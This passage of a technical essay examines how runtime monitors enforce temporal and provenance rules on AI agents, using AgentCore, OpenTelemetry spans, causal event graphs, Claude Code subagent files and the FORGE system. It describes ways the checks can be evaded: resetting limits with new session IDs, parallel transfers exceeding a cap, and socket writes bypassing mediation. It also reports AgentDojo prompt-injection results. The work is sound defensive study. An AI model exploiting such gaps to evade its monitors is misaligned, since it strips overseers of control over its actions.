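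A policy engine that can only permit or deny actions can't enforce every MFOTL formula. Hublet, Basin and Krstić study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. AgentCore can only suppress actions, so it can block a refund that has no policy check but can't make the agent send an email before a deadline. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add support for rules about what must eventually happen.

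### Sessions

A temporal condition covers only events from the current policy session. The application generates a session ID and sends it in a header with each request. If the engine has a temporal policy, requests without a session ID fail. AgentCore combines the ID with the end user's identity, so two users who send the same ID have separate histories. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the engine's open sessions, and the next session starts with no history.

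Starting a new session removes facts, and as with any missing fact, the effect depends on the rule. Under R1 the agent has to repeat the policy check before the refund, which is a nuisance, but under R2 it can read the customer notes in one session and issue the refund in another. AWS warns that a caller can likewise reset a limit on the number of calls by choosing a new ID.

If the application keeps the old ID after the rewind in the example, a Dogwood version of R3 accepts the abandoned approval. Starting a new session excludes the approval but also discards the policy check.

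S's calls belong to the same history only if they arrive with the same session ID and user identity. If a request passes through infrastructure outside AgentCore, the developer also has to write code that forwards an access token with it. Without the token, temporal policies don't apply further along the chain.

### Three transfers under one cap

The Dogwood release included a rule that works on calls made one at a time and fails on parallel ones, as InfoQ recounts. An agent may transfer at most 5,000 dollars, and it sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars before any of them has settled. In the form AWS documents, the cap could read:

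```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway address>"
)
when temporal {
    exists (total: Long).
        (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer"::request{
                    eventResource: resource, input.amount: amt }
                && tp(t)))) == total
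        && total > 5000
};
```

Changing `request` to `response` produces the faulty version. AWS says that a session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time, so the engine decides on the transfers one after another, but the tool can still be working on the first when the third arrives:

| Transfer | Sum of requests | Verdict | Sum of responses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
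| First | 2,000 | Permit | 0 | Permit |
| Second | 4,000 | Permit | 0 | Permit |
| Third | 6,000 | Deny | 0 | Permit |

Summing responses lets 6,000 dollars leave the account, and it would permit any number of further transfers that arrived before the first response. The sum of requests includes the transfer awaiting a decision, but that transfer has no response yet. So even when the agent waits for each transfer to settle, the responses add up to only 4,000 dollars when the third request arrives. The check permits the third transfer unless the author adds the current amount to the sum, and it stops only the fourth.

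Requests have a drawback too, since a transfer that the engine permits but the bank rejects still uses up part of the cap. This error is the safer one for a spending limit, because a request is the first sign that money may move. R1 needs the opposite choice, because a request for a policy check doesn't show whether the order passed.

AWS's example of a one-time approval has a similar gap. The rule permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. It has to check for completed transfers rather than requests, because the current request would otherwise block itself. But if the agent sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the engine evaluates the second, so under the documented rules one approval would cover both. Comparing the number of transfer requests with the number of approvals would close the gap, but a failed transfer would then use up an approval.

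### Why AWS tells developers to wait

AWS advises developers to wait for a call's response before sending any request that depends on that call. AgentCore records the response shortly after the call completes, so a refund request sent too soon may reach the engine before the policy check's result is in the history. R1 would then deny a refund whose check had already passed. A note in AWS's guide for policy authors gives the stricter advice to wait until AgentCore has recorded the response, which an application may have no direct way of seeing.

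Timestamps are better evidence of dependence when the agent waits for the results it needs before sending each request. Every response that a request depends on then has an earlier timestamp than the request. But an earlier response doesn't prove dependence, because the agent may never have seen it or may not have received it before sending the request.

Suppose the model requests `policy_check` and `issue_refund` in the same turn, and the program sends the check immediately but holds the refund in a queue. The engine permits the refund if the check passes before the refund leaves the queue, and denies it if the refund leaves first. In both cases the model made the same choice, without knowing the result of the check.

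This may be good enough for R1. The gateway had the result before it let the refund through, so a failed check would have stopped the payment whether or not the model had received the result. But if a rule requires the agent to read the order before choosing an amount, the same timestamps don't show that it did.

Similarly, a Dogwood policy that forbids `issue_refund` after a `read_file` response would deny e14, but would have permitted it if it had occurred 0.3 seconds earlier. The notes had not reached the main agent at either time.

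## Links to the enclosing span or subagent call

Enclosure links point from an operation to the one it ran inside. In the example run, the customer notes arrived at 30.8 seconds and the refund went out at 31.0. Enclosure links can record that a subagent read the notes and the main agent issued the refund, which these times don't show.

Tracing systems usually store these links in spans. In OpenTelemetry, a span has its own identifier, a start and an end time, a trace identifier that it shares with every other span in its trace, and the identifier of at most one enclosing span, which OpenTelemetry calls the parent. Without the model calls, branch B has this span tree:

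```
main        invoke_agent refund-desk       from e11
├── s       invoke_agent notes-reader      e11 to e15
│   └── notes   execute_tool read_file     e12 to e13
├── refund  execute_tool issue_refund      from e14
└── email   execute_tool send_email        from e16
```

The tree contains four enclosure links:

```
RanIn(s, main).  RanIn(notes, s).  RanIn(refund, main).  RanIn(email, main).
```

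An operation is inside a subagent call if a chain of links leads from the operation up to the call. The chain can have any length, so the rule is recursive:

```
Inside(x, c) :- RanIn(x, c).
Inside(x, c) :- RanIn(x, b), Inside(b, c).
```

From the four links, the engine derives that the notes are inside both `s` and `main`, and that the refund and the email are inside `main` only. The recursion has the same form as the ancestry rule for predecessor links, but following enclosure links from the refund leads to an agent invocation that was still running at the time, rather than to earlier events.

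An enclosing span can end before a span it encloses. If the main agent had finished without waiting for S, `s` would have ended after `main` but would still link to `main`.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry's general format defines spans, and its conventions for generative AI name the agent operations a span can represent, such as `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `chat` (a call to a model). Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* shows a typical tree, in which an `invoke_agent` span encloses three model calls and two tool executions as siblings.

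In that tree, the model call that requested a search and the search itself are siblings. The enclosure links therefore show that the same agent did both, but not that the model call led to the search.

Older versions of the conventions had one kind of `invoke_agent` span. OpenTelemetry later split it into a client span, for calls to an agent on a remote service, and an internal span, for an agent that runs in the same process as its caller. The same revision added `invoke_workflow` for predefined sequences of steps. Greptime dates these changes to version 1.41.

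The split matters for rules about nesting because the caller of a remote agent can only record how long it waited. If S ran on a remote service, the `read_file` span would appear beneath `s` only if that service recorded its own spans and received the identifiers of the caller's span. Greptime describes the same problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Without those identifiers, the agent and the tool server produce two separate traces. If both support W3C Trace Context, a standard for sending trace and span identifiers with a request, the server's span attaches beneath the client's. The trace then contains two nested spans for one tool call, so a rule that counts calls must count only one of them.

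Spans can identify the conversation, session or thread they belong to with an optional attribute, `gen_ai.conversation.id`. The conversation has no span of its own. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, instrumentation should set the attribute when the value is readily available, for example because the framework manages the conversation history. Application developers who manage the history themselves may add it, so it can be missing from some or all of a program's spans. Claude Code sets the attribute, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company.

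These names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* and the attribute list in its *Gen AI* both carry a notice that the conventions now have their own repository and the old pages are no longer maintained. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026, alongside version 1.42.0 of the general conventions. On 21 August, the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Wang also lists a `plan` operation, which the older lists lack.

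A rule written against one version may therefore miss spans from another. The conventions also don't produce spans by themselves. According to a blog post by OpenTelemetry (2026), someone has to find suitable extension points in each framework, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes.

### Equal identifiers and shared ancestry

A span tree gives R3, which requires an approval "in the same task", two kinds of test. One compares identifiers:

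```
SameTask(x, y) :- Conversation(x, i), Conversation(y, i).
```

The other follows enclosure links. Asking only for a shared ancestor is too weak, because any two spans in one tree share the root, so the test would be no stricter than comparing trace identifiers. The rule has to name the kind of ancestor it wants, such as the nearest agent invocation:

```
OwnCall(x, c) :- RanIn(x, c), InvokeAgent(c).
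OwnCall(x, c) :- RanIn(x, b), not InvokeAgent(b), OwnCall(b, c).
```

Two operations belong to the same agent call if `OwnCall` gives the same c for both. R3 could also accept an approval given to any agent whose job encloses the refund:

```
Approved(r) :- Refund(r), Approval(a), Before(a, r),
               OwnCall(a, c), Inside(r, c).
```

The differences appear when a subagent issues the refund. In the table, subagent S issues it after an approval from one of four places. All spans carry the conversation identifier, and the program opens a new root span for each user request.

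| Who received the approval | Same conversation identifier | Same agent call | Approval's job encloses the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| S itself | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The main agent, which started S | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Another subagent of the main agent | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| The main agent, in an earlier request | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The last column fits the principle that a subagent may inherit permissions from the agent that started it but not from its siblings. It still doesn't settle R3 for the abandoned approval, e10. As with invocations, both ancestry tests accept the approval if one `invoke_agent` span stays open through the rewind, and reject it if the program opens a new root span afterwards.

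In OpenTelemetry, `gen_ai.agent.id` identifies an agent, such as an assistant that a developer has set up with a provider. Two calls to the same agent can have the same value, so a rule can't use it to determine whether an approval and a refund belong to the same call.

An identifier is less precise than ancestry but more robust to lost records. If the span `s` never reaches the log, the chain from `notes` to `main` breaks, but the trace identifier on `notes` still connects that span to the rest of the run. Live checking has the same problem even when no records are lost, because OpenTelemetry normally exports a span only when it ends. When the main agent issues the refund, a collector may already have the finished `notes` span but not the link from `s` to `main`, because `s` has not ended. `Inside(notes, main)` can't be derived until S has reported.

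### When one subagent starts another

If each event stores the identifier of the agent call it belongs to, but nothing records which call started which, the nesting is clear only as long as the main agent starts every subagent. Once subagents can start others, runs with different nesting can have the same identifiers.

Take a rule that forbids any refund inside the job given to S, perhaps because S reads text written by customers. In both runs below, the main agent starts two subagents and S starts one:

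```
first run                      second run

main                           main
├── S                          ├── S
│   └── U: issues a refund     │   └── T: reads the notes
└── T: reads the notes         └── U: issues a refund
```

The rule fails in the first run and holds in the second. The stored facts are the same in both:

```
StartsAgent(a).  StartsAgent(b).  StartsAgent(c).
InCall(a, main). InCall(b, main). InCall(c, s).
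NotesResult(n).  InCall(n, t).
Refund(r).       InCall(r, u).
```

Recording one of the missing facts, `RanIn`, would distinguish the two runs. If the first run has `RanIn(u, s)` and the second has `RanIn(u, main)`, the rule for `Inside` gives the right answer in both.

Storing each call's depth would also distinguish these two runs, because U is two levels down in the first and one level down in the second. But depth doesn't identify the enclosing call. If the main agent starts S and V, and each starts one subagent, both new subagents are at depth two and the record doesn't show which one S started.

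AgentEnsemble, a framework for running groups of agents, records the depth of a nested delegation but no identifier for the enclosing delegation, according to its *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*. The new span therefore attaches to the task as a whole. The document describes the resulting tree as correct but flatter than the real run, and leaves the fix, an additional identifier, for later work. The flatter tree shows no false enclosure, but a rule against refunds inside S's job would miss a refund by an agent that S had started.

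### Siblings, and what passes between them

Enclosure links don't record the order of siblings. If a policy check and a refund both ran directly inside `main`, their links are the same whichever came first, so R1 can't be checked from the links alone. Each span's start and end times supply an order, but clocks and overlapping operations introduce errors.

R4 fails in the example because the email depends on the customer notes, but no chain of enclosure links shows this. The chain from `notes` goes up to `s` and then to `main`, and the chain from `email` goes straight to `main`. They meet at `main`, as do the chains from every other operation on the branch. The tree would have the same shape if S's report had never reached the main agent.

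A rule can try to fill the gap by assuming that a finished call passes everything inside it to whatever its caller does next:

```
MayInfluence(x, m) :- Inside(x, c), RanIn(c, p), RanIn(m, p), EndsBefore(c, m).
```

This works for the example. S's call ended before the email began, so the engine finds that the notes may have influenced the email. The refund began while S was still running, so the engine finds no possible influence on the refund. But if the model requests S and the email in the same turn and the program runs them one after the other, the engine wrongly reports a possible influence.

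OpenTelemetry has its own mechanism for relations other than enclosure. A span can store any number of span links, which point to other spans in the same trace or in different ones. The email's span could have a link to `s`:

```
Link(email, s).

FromNotes(m) :- Link(m, c), Inside(n, c), ReadsNotes(n).
```

Here `ReadsNotes(n)` means that span n is a read of the customer notes. The engine now detects the breach of R4. Span links can also record the join that a single predecessor link misses, because one model call can link to the spans of all the tools whose results it read. OpenTelemetry's tracing specification suggests a similar use, where an operation that combines the results of several parallel operations links to each of them.

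The specification says only that linked spans are causally related. Its other examples include an operation that processes a batch of incoming requests and a trace that continues from another trace. A program can describe a link with attributes, but the specification doesn't define link types. OpenTracing, one of the two projects that merged to form OpenTelemetry, distinguished between `child_of`, where the enclosing operation depends on the result, and `follows_from`, where it does not. OpenTelemetry keeps these names only as attribute values for compatibility with older software.

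A link from the email to `s` could therefore mean that the email used S's report, was a second attempt at something S had tried, or was prompted by S's job in some looser way. Treating every link as an influence is cautious for R4, but it could hide a breach of R1. For example, a link between a policy check and a refund might record only that both came from one batch. The next section covers dependency edges, which are links with a single fixed meaning.

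### Nested words

Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan introduced nested words in 2006 to describe data with both an order and a nesting, such as the run of a program that calls procedures or a document with nested tags. A nested word is a sequence of positions 1, 2, …, n with a matching relation ⇝ between calls and returns. Three conditions apply:

1. If i ⇝ j, then i < j.
2. Each position belongs to at most one matched pair.
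3. Pairs do not cross, so i ⇝ j and i′ ⇝ j′ never occur with i < i′ < j < j′.

The full definition also allows calls without returns, as in a trace that stops partway, and returns without calls.

Suppose the main agent had waited for S before issuing the refund:

| Position | Event | Matched with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main agent starts S | 4 |
| 2 | S calls `read_file` | 3 |
| 3 | The notes arrive | 2 |
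| 4 | S's report arrives | 1 |
| 5 | The main agent issues the refund | |
| 6 | The main agent sends the email | |

"Inside this call" no longer needs recursion, because everything between a call and its return is inside it:

```
Inside(x, i) :- Match(i, j), i < x, x < j.
```

Some rules need both the order and the matching. Suppose every agent that issues a refund must first pass a policy check in its own job. Order alone would let any earlier check satisfy the rule, even one by an unrelated subagent, and nesting alone would let a check made after the refund satisfy it. A nested word can express the full condition that the check comes before the refund and that any call boundaries between them belong to calls that have already returned. It can also relate the start of a call to its return, for example to require that S's report refers to the order named in the request that started S.

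A finite automaton can't check such rules when calls can nest to any depth, because as it reads a sequence it stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Alur and Madhusudan's automata can save a state at each call and use it again at the matching return. They keep many useful properties of ordinary finite automata. For example, an algorithm can decide whether one policy allows every trace that another allows.

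### Background work breaks the nesting

In the real example, the main agent did not wait for S to return. If positions follow the log, S's call at e11 matches its return at e15, and the `read_file` call at e12 matches its result at e13. The refund, e14, lies between e11 and e15, so the rule above places it inside S. Because S's job bans refunds, this causes a false alarm.

The sequence still meets all three conditions for a nested word, so the reader gets no warning. The nested word would be the same if S had issued the refund itself, just after reading the notes. No rule based only on the sequence and its matching can therefore be correct for both runs.

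Overlapping work sometimes shows up in the log as crossed pairs. If the log also contained the refund's result, and it arrived after S's report, the refund's pair would cross S's pair. The pairs of two background subagents cross if S starts, T starts, S reports and then T reports. A crossing proves that two operations overlapped, but operations whose pairs don't cross weren't necessarily nested.

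Explicit enclosure links avoid the error because the program records where each operation ran, so the reader doesn't have to infer it. In the span tree at the start of this section, the refund links to `main` regardless of what S was doing. Alternatively, each agent can have its own nested word. This puts S's events in a separate sequence, so e14 can't fall inside it, but the program must record another link to connect the sequences. A trace viewer that infers nesting from start and end times also wrongly places the refund inside S, because the refund at 31.0 falls within the period when S was running.

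### Attaching a finished trace to its caller

If each agent keeps its own record, something has to join the records afterwards. Foldvik (2026), in *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, gives a formal account of this step. A causal-temporal event graph, or CTEG, has four parts:

- a finite directed graph G of events
- a root event r, with no incoming edge, from which every other event is reachable and where every other event has exactly one incoming edge
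- a timestamp t(x) for each event, with t(x) < t(y) whenever an edge leads from x to y
- a type τ(x) for each event, from a fixed finite set.

The graph is therefore a tree. Its edges are meant to show which event caused which, so they are more like predecessor links pointing forwards than links to an enclosing span. Siblings may have equal timestamps.

Grafting joins two such trees. Given G₁, G₂ with no events in common, and an event p in G₁, the graft keeps all existing events and edges and adds a single edge from p to the root r₂ of G₂. The composition lemma says that the result is a CTEG exactly when

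t₁(p) < t₂(r₂).

The new edge gives r₂ its one incoming edge and leaves every other event's incoming edges unchanged. Everything in G₂ becomes reachable through p. No cycle can form, because no edge leads back from G₂ to G₁. Time already increases along all the old edges, so only the new edge needs checking. The parent agent doesn't need to look inside the subagent's trace.

Foldvik then defines how traces grow. A trace starts as a single root event. At each step, an agent either adds new events beneath an existing event or grafts in the finished trace of a subagent, which may have used subagents of its own. The main theorem states that, in the smallest set of construction histories closed under both kinds of step, every trace in every history is a CTEG. This set is a least fixed point, like the result of evaluating a Datalog program, and the proof is by induction on nesting depth.

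The trace of an interrupted run is also well formed, because every step leaves a valid tree, but it may be incomplete. If the program crashes after S has read the notes but before the main agent grafts in S's trace, the main trace is a valid CTEG with no record of the read.

Foldvik describes a parent that waits for its subagent, but the definitions also cover subagents that run in the background. The main agent can add the refund beneath e11 and graft in S's trace later, because the lemma compares only the times of e11 and e12. Until the graft, the main trace gives a checker no record of what S has done.

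A finished CTEG doesn't show how deeply the subagents were nested. Foldvik proves that allowing one level of subagents produces the same construction histories as allowing any number of levels. The parent receives only the finished trace, and an agent without subagents could have built that trace by adding events one at a time, each after its cause. To apply rules only inside a subagent call, the program therefore has to mark the root of each subagent's trace, for instance with a special event type. Foldvik leaves open how to show the depth in the structure itself.

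### The choice of parent

The theorem guarantees the form of the tree but not that its edges are true. Foldvik separates well-formed structure from correct structure and leaves the second to a choice of parenthood, meaning a policy for deciding which earlier event each new event attaches to. In the example, the main agent must decide where to attach S's report, e15. Here are two of the options:

```
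beneath the refund                 beneath S's last event

e11 -+- e14 - e15 - e16            e11 -+- e14
     |                                  |
     +- e12 - e13                       +- e12 - e13 - e15 - e16
```

Both trees are valid. In the left tree, everything beneath e12 happened inside S, so a rule can use the tree to check enclosure. But an ancestry check of R4 misses the breach, as it did with predecessor links. In the right tree, the check finds the breach, but the email appears to have happened inside S. The refund is also no longer an ancestor of the email, so a rule that an email must follow a refund would raise a false alarm. A single edge per event can't record both enclosure and dependence here.

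Foldvik also notes that when a parent agent continues after a subagent finishes, it has no principled way to pick which of the subagent's internal events led to the continuation unless it inspects the subagent's trace. Allowing several parents per event would be one solution, but Foldvik leaves that to future work, along with messages between agents that didn't start one another.

Timestamps alone don't determine each event's parent. Foldvik gives two trees in which the same four events occur in the same order but have different causes. If all the timestamps differ, each event after the root could have any earlier event as its parent, so four events allow 3! = 6 trees. The sixteen events of the example allow 15!, about 1.3 trillion. Foldvik concludes that agents should record the edges while they run.

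Foldvik proposes storing events in a table, with one row for each event's identifier, timestamp, type, content, session identifier and a reference to its parent. A single query by session identifier retrieves the whole run, and the tree can then be rebuilt from the parent references. Rule authors can therefore both compare identifiers and trace an event's ancestry. The tree also allows a Merkle hash, a short code computed from all its events, which reveals any later change to the record.

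### Claude Code's subagent files

Claude Code leaves the traces apart. The blog post *Inside the subagent trace file* examines the files that version 2.1.150 writes. Each subagent invocation gets its own identifier, `agentId`, and a transcript in a folder named after the main session:

```
<main session>.jsonl
<main session>/subagents/agent-<agentId>.jsonl
<main session>/subagents/agent-<agentId>.meta.json
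```

A reader can follow the connection in either direction. The main transcript stores the `agentId` with the subagent's result, which a reader can use to find the subagent's file. The `.meta.json` file contains a `toolUseId`, which identifies the tool call that started the subagent. No line of the subagent's transcript refers to the main session or to that call. The transcript's first record has an empty `parentUuid`, so the predecessor links from S's events end at that record.

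In Foldvik's terms, the transcript is a tree that nobody has grafted yet, and `toolUseId` identifies the place to attach it. One rule turns the metadata into enclosure links:

```
RanIn(x, c) :- InFile(x, f), StartedBy(f, c).
```

`StartedBy(f, c)` means tool call c started the subagent whose transcript is file f. If someone copies the transcripts without their folder names or metadata files, the subagent's records alone don't show where they belong, although the main transcript still contains the `agentId`.

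Two fields are easy to misread, `sessionId` and `sourceToolAssistantUUID`. The post reports that each subagent invocation has its own `sessionId`. The main session's identifier appears only in the folder's name. If R3 compared `sessionId` values, it would reject the user's approval of a refund issued by S when the user gave that approval to the main agent. OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier, by contrast, could be the same for both agents. `sourceToolAssistantUUID` connects a tool result to the request for that tool within the subagent's own file. It doesn't identify the call that started the subagent, although its name suggests that it does.

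Every record in a subagent's transcript also has `isSidechain` set to true. This flag separates subagent records from main ones, but it has the same value for every subagent, so it can't be used to tell which call a record belongs to.

Version 2.1.150 did not let subagents start other subagents, so all the transcripts could sit in one folder without ambiguity. Newer versions do, and the flag and the folder alone can't show which agent started which. If the metadata still identifies the starting call, a reader can look for that call in the other subagents' transcripts as well as the main one, and the recursive rule for `Inside` works unchanged. The post recommends rebuilding the call tree from identifiers rather than relying on folder depth.

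The main transcript contains a summary of each subagent's work. In the post's example, the summary gives a duration of about 132 seconds, a total of 180,020 tokens and seven tool calls, four of which read files, but it doesn't name the files. If S's job had produced this summary, R4 would be impossible to check from the main transcript, because a read of the customer notes would look like any other read. A checker that loads both transcripts has to avoid counting the same work twice, because the subagent's transcript lists the same seven calls in full.

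A trace can record a file edit without linking it to the agent that made it. Claude Code saves snapshots of edited files so that users can rewind, and it writes the snapshot records to the main transcript even when a subagent made the edit. According to the post, to find out which agent made an edit, one has to compare the snapshot's time with the subagent's transcript. When several agents work at once, that comparison can assign the edit to the wrong one, just as the timing of the refund in the example places it inside S.

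## Dependency edges and vector clocks

If each event has only one link, the trace can link S's report at e15 to either the refund or the notes that S read, but not both. With dependency edges, an event can link to every earlier event that may have influenced it, so the trace can store both `DependsOn(e15, e13)` and `DependsOn(e15, e14)`.

### Several predecessors for one event

These are the most direct edges in the example run, with each event followed by the events it depends on:

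```
e2: e1          e7:  e6           e12: e11
e3: e2          e8:  e7           e13: e12
e4: e2          e9:  e5, e8       e14: e11
e5: e4          e10: e9           e15: e13, e14
e6: e3          e11: e5, e8       e16: e15
```

There are 18 edges, three more than the 15 predecessor links. The extra edges record the joins at e9, e11 and e15.

The recursive rule for R4, which forbids emails that depend on the notes, can follow these edges:

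```
Violates4(m) :- Email(m), FromNotes(m).
FromNotes(e) :- NotesResult(e).
FromNotes(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromNotes(d).
```

An auditor can work backwards from the email, e16. This event did not deliver the notes, so it breaks R4 only if something it depends on came from them. Its one edge leads to e15, which has edges to e14 and e13. The path through e14, the refund, goes back through e11 to the start of the run without reaching the notes. But e13 is the result that delivered the notes to S, so the engine derives `FromNotes` for e13, e15 and e16, and R4 fails.

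The same edges supply `Before`:

```
Before(x, y) :- DependsOn(y, x).
Before(x, z) :- Before(x, y), DependsOn(z, y).
```

These rules derive the same 98 pairs that happens-before orders. R1 holds because a path leads from the refund through e11 to the policy check result, e5. No path leads from the refund to the notes or the abandoned approval, so R2 holds if it is about influence, and R3 fails.

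Edges alone don't always show whether two unordered events were concurrent or on alternative branches. The edges would be the same if the user had never rewound and the program had instead started two background agents after e8, one for e9 and e10 and one for the rest. Checking a rule that forbids two agents from working on one order at the same time requires telling these cases apart. If a later event depends on both events, they were concurrent, because no history contains two alternatives. Here e15 depends on both e13 and e14, so they were concurrent.

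### How FORGE records dependencies

FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues that first circulated in February 2026 as PCAS, checks rules before an agent acts. It uses a graph of dependency edges that follows the happens-before relation. The order comes from each participant's own sequence of events, the messages it receives, and tool calls with their results.

To build the graph, FORGE wraps the functions that call models, run tools and pass messages. Each wrapper reports the event that the function produced and the earlier events that went into it. FORGE adds one edge for each of those earlier events:

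| New event | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Model output | Every message in the history that the program passed to the model |
| Tool result | The event that started the call, and any messages the tool read |
| Message from one agent to another | The single message that went into the sending step |
| User message | The most recent message in the user's view of the conversation |

At e11 the model had e1 to e8 in its context, so FORGE would add eight edges instead of the two listed above. The other six don't change `Before`, because paths already lead to those events.

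The entry for user messages is a convention, and Palumbo and colleagues don't claim that the last message caused the next one. After the rewind in the example, the user's view would end at e8. A new message would then have no edge to branch A, even though the user remembers that branch.

FORGE also has to connect each tool call to the model output that requested it. Some frameworks use that output to build an object for each call, and FORGE tags the object with the output's identifier. In other cases, it stores the identifier in a variable that the running code can read, for example when a tool sends a web request.

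The backward slice of an event is the set of all events that happen before it. The refund's slice contains nine events, e1 to e8 and e11. The email's slice contains 13 events, all except the email itself and the two events on branch A.

### From the graph to a decision

When an agent is about to act, FORGE pauses the call and finds the event that initiated it. It then waits until the rule engine has received the action's whole backward slice. FORGE gives every graph update a sequence number, and each decision request includes the number the engine must reach before deciding. These numbers only control delivery and don't affect the order that the rules use.

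A slice and its event together form a set with no missing causes. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), a formal treatment of security events, calls such a set a consistent causal cut. Without the wait, the engine might evaluate the email before receiving e13, and R4 would then pass.

The engine combines the graph with facts about the proposed action and the authenticated user. If any rule derives `Deny`, FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation. Otherwise, the action runs if some rule derives `Allow`. If no rule derives either, a default setting applies.

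One of the published policies stops a coding agent from pushing code that a security scanner hasn't checked. In simplified form:

```
Covered(e, a) :- Push(a), Edit(e), PassedScan(s), Before(e, s), Before(s, a).
Deny(a)       :- Push(a), Edit(e), not Covered(e, a).
```

The agent can't satisfy this rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. If one agent edits while another scans, a log could list the scan after the edit even though the scanner worked on an older copy. The graph would have no path from the edit to the scan, so the scan wouldn't satisfy the rule.

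FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs if mediation is complete and observation is faithful. Complete mediation means that every action a rule covers reaches the monitor before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts correctly describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities that the rules use.

Both conditions depend on wrapping the right functions. FORGE wraps the tool functions of several agent frameworks and the request functions of two web libraries, but code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses it. Observation can fail if a wrapped function starts several tasks internally and one of them acts before FORGE has recorded what the others produced.

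### The AgentDojo comparison

The largest security test of FORGE uses AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the results of banking, Slack, travel and office tools. Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo's built-in agent, based on GPT-4o, in eight configurations. Each configuration went through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs.

Two of the defences are policies that run inside FORGE. The first comes from FIDES, an earlier information-flow control system, and forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The second, the provenance policy, examines individual arguments, so it can allow a payment to an account the user named even if the agent has since read an untrusted document.

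The researchers tested each defence with and without an additional measure that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results. These are the figures with it:

| Defence added to the repeated request | Successful attacks | Successful attacks, excluding blocked ones | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
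| A model preselects the allowed tools | 3.1% | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The third column corrects for AgentDojo scoring one Slack attack as successful when the agent attempts the calls, even if FORGE blocks them all. After this correction, ten of 4,745 attacks succeeded under the provenance policy. In all ten, the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's hotel, and FORGE had no tool call to block.

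The provenance policy completed 29.3 percentage points more ordinary tasks than the FIDES policy at about the same level of security, but both used the same event graph, so the encoding can't explain the difference. The provenance policy gains much of its precision by checking whether a destination or target appears in the user's request or in trusted records. A linear log also contains the request and those records. AgentDojo also runs one agent in one conversation, so a graph and a list should show nearly the same earlier events for each action.

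None of the other evaluations compares the graph with a linear log either. In five trials of an attack designed to steal secret files, the unprotected agent leaked them every time and FORGE stopped every leak. On a customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks, although one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The median check took less than a millisecond. In each case the baseline had no rule enforcement, so a list-based monitor might have achieved the same gains.

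The multi-agent test would suit the comparison better. In it, five kinds of agent study drug safety, and each new delegation needs its own approval before it can query a government database. Without FORGE, agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials, and with FORGE they made none. A monitor that relied on log order might have accepted an approval that belonged to a different delegation, but the researchers didn't test such a monitor.

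*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) is less relevant here than it looks. It built dependency graphs for 550 synthetic multi-agent failures and ranked events by their likelihood of being the root cause. The full method ranked the correct event first in 94.9% of cases. Position features alone achieved 87.3%, while features of the graph's structure, such as the number of edges at an event, achieved 34.5%.

These figures don't show that log order beats the graph. The position features are an event's place in the log, its place counted from the end, its distance from the error and its depth. Under the published formulas, the first two add up to the same total for every event, so they can't affect the ranking. The other two appear to be measured on the graph. The failures are also artificial, and 60% of the bugs are in the second or third step.

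### Within one stream, dependency is order

FORGE makes each model output depend on every message in its context. If the program passes the whole conversation to the model at every turn, every earlier message in that stream may have influenced each later output, so dependency order is the same as chronological order. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* likewise treats a sequential run as the special case in which the graph is a chain.

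For a single agent, the graph therefore uses far more edges than it needs to store a list. In a conversation of 1,000 messages where the model writes every second message, the model outputs have 250,000 direct edges from earlier messages. Linking each message to the previous one takes 999 edges and gives the same order.

The graph is more precise than the log only where work splits. In the example run, the 22 pairs that the log wrongly orders all involve parallel tool calls, a background subagent or an abandoned branch, and dependency edges leave all of them unordered.

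A program can gain precision within a stream by giving the model less to read. If a separate model call wrote the email from the order record alone, the email would not depend on the notes. Any reply the model wrote after reading the notes still depends on them and may repeat their contents, so deleting the notes from a long conversation usually isn't enough.

For the same reason, a rule like R4 never lets an agent make harmless use of the notes. Palumbo and colleagues encountered this problem in OpenClaw, a personal assistant. A manager asks whether the user is free that week, and the assistant's first answer mentions doctor's appointments. A rule rejects it, and the model rewrites it using the rejected version and the rule's feedback. The second answer gives only the free and busy times but still depends on the private notes, so the policy needs a language model to judge whether the text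 reveals why the user is busy, and that model can be wrong.

### Extra and missing edges

Palumbo and colleagues treat extra edges as the safer error, which is right for bans such as R2 and R4. For rules that require an earlier event, the effects are reversed:

| Error | Bans (R2, R4) | Requirements (R1, R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edge | Blocks a harmless action | Can let an action through without a valid check or approval |
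| Missing edge | Can let a harmful action through | Blocks an action that had a valid check or approval |

The airline policy's confirmation requirement is too easy to satisfy. The customer must confirm before the agent changes a reservation, but the confirmation can come from anywhere in the causal history and doesn't have to be for that reservation. A customer's agreement to one change therefore also satisfies the rule for the next. The retail policy avoids this by tying a carried-over confirmation to a specific order.

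A schema can support both kinds of rule by separating possible dependence from known dependence. R4 would follow every edge, while R1 would follow only edges for results known to have been in the model's context.

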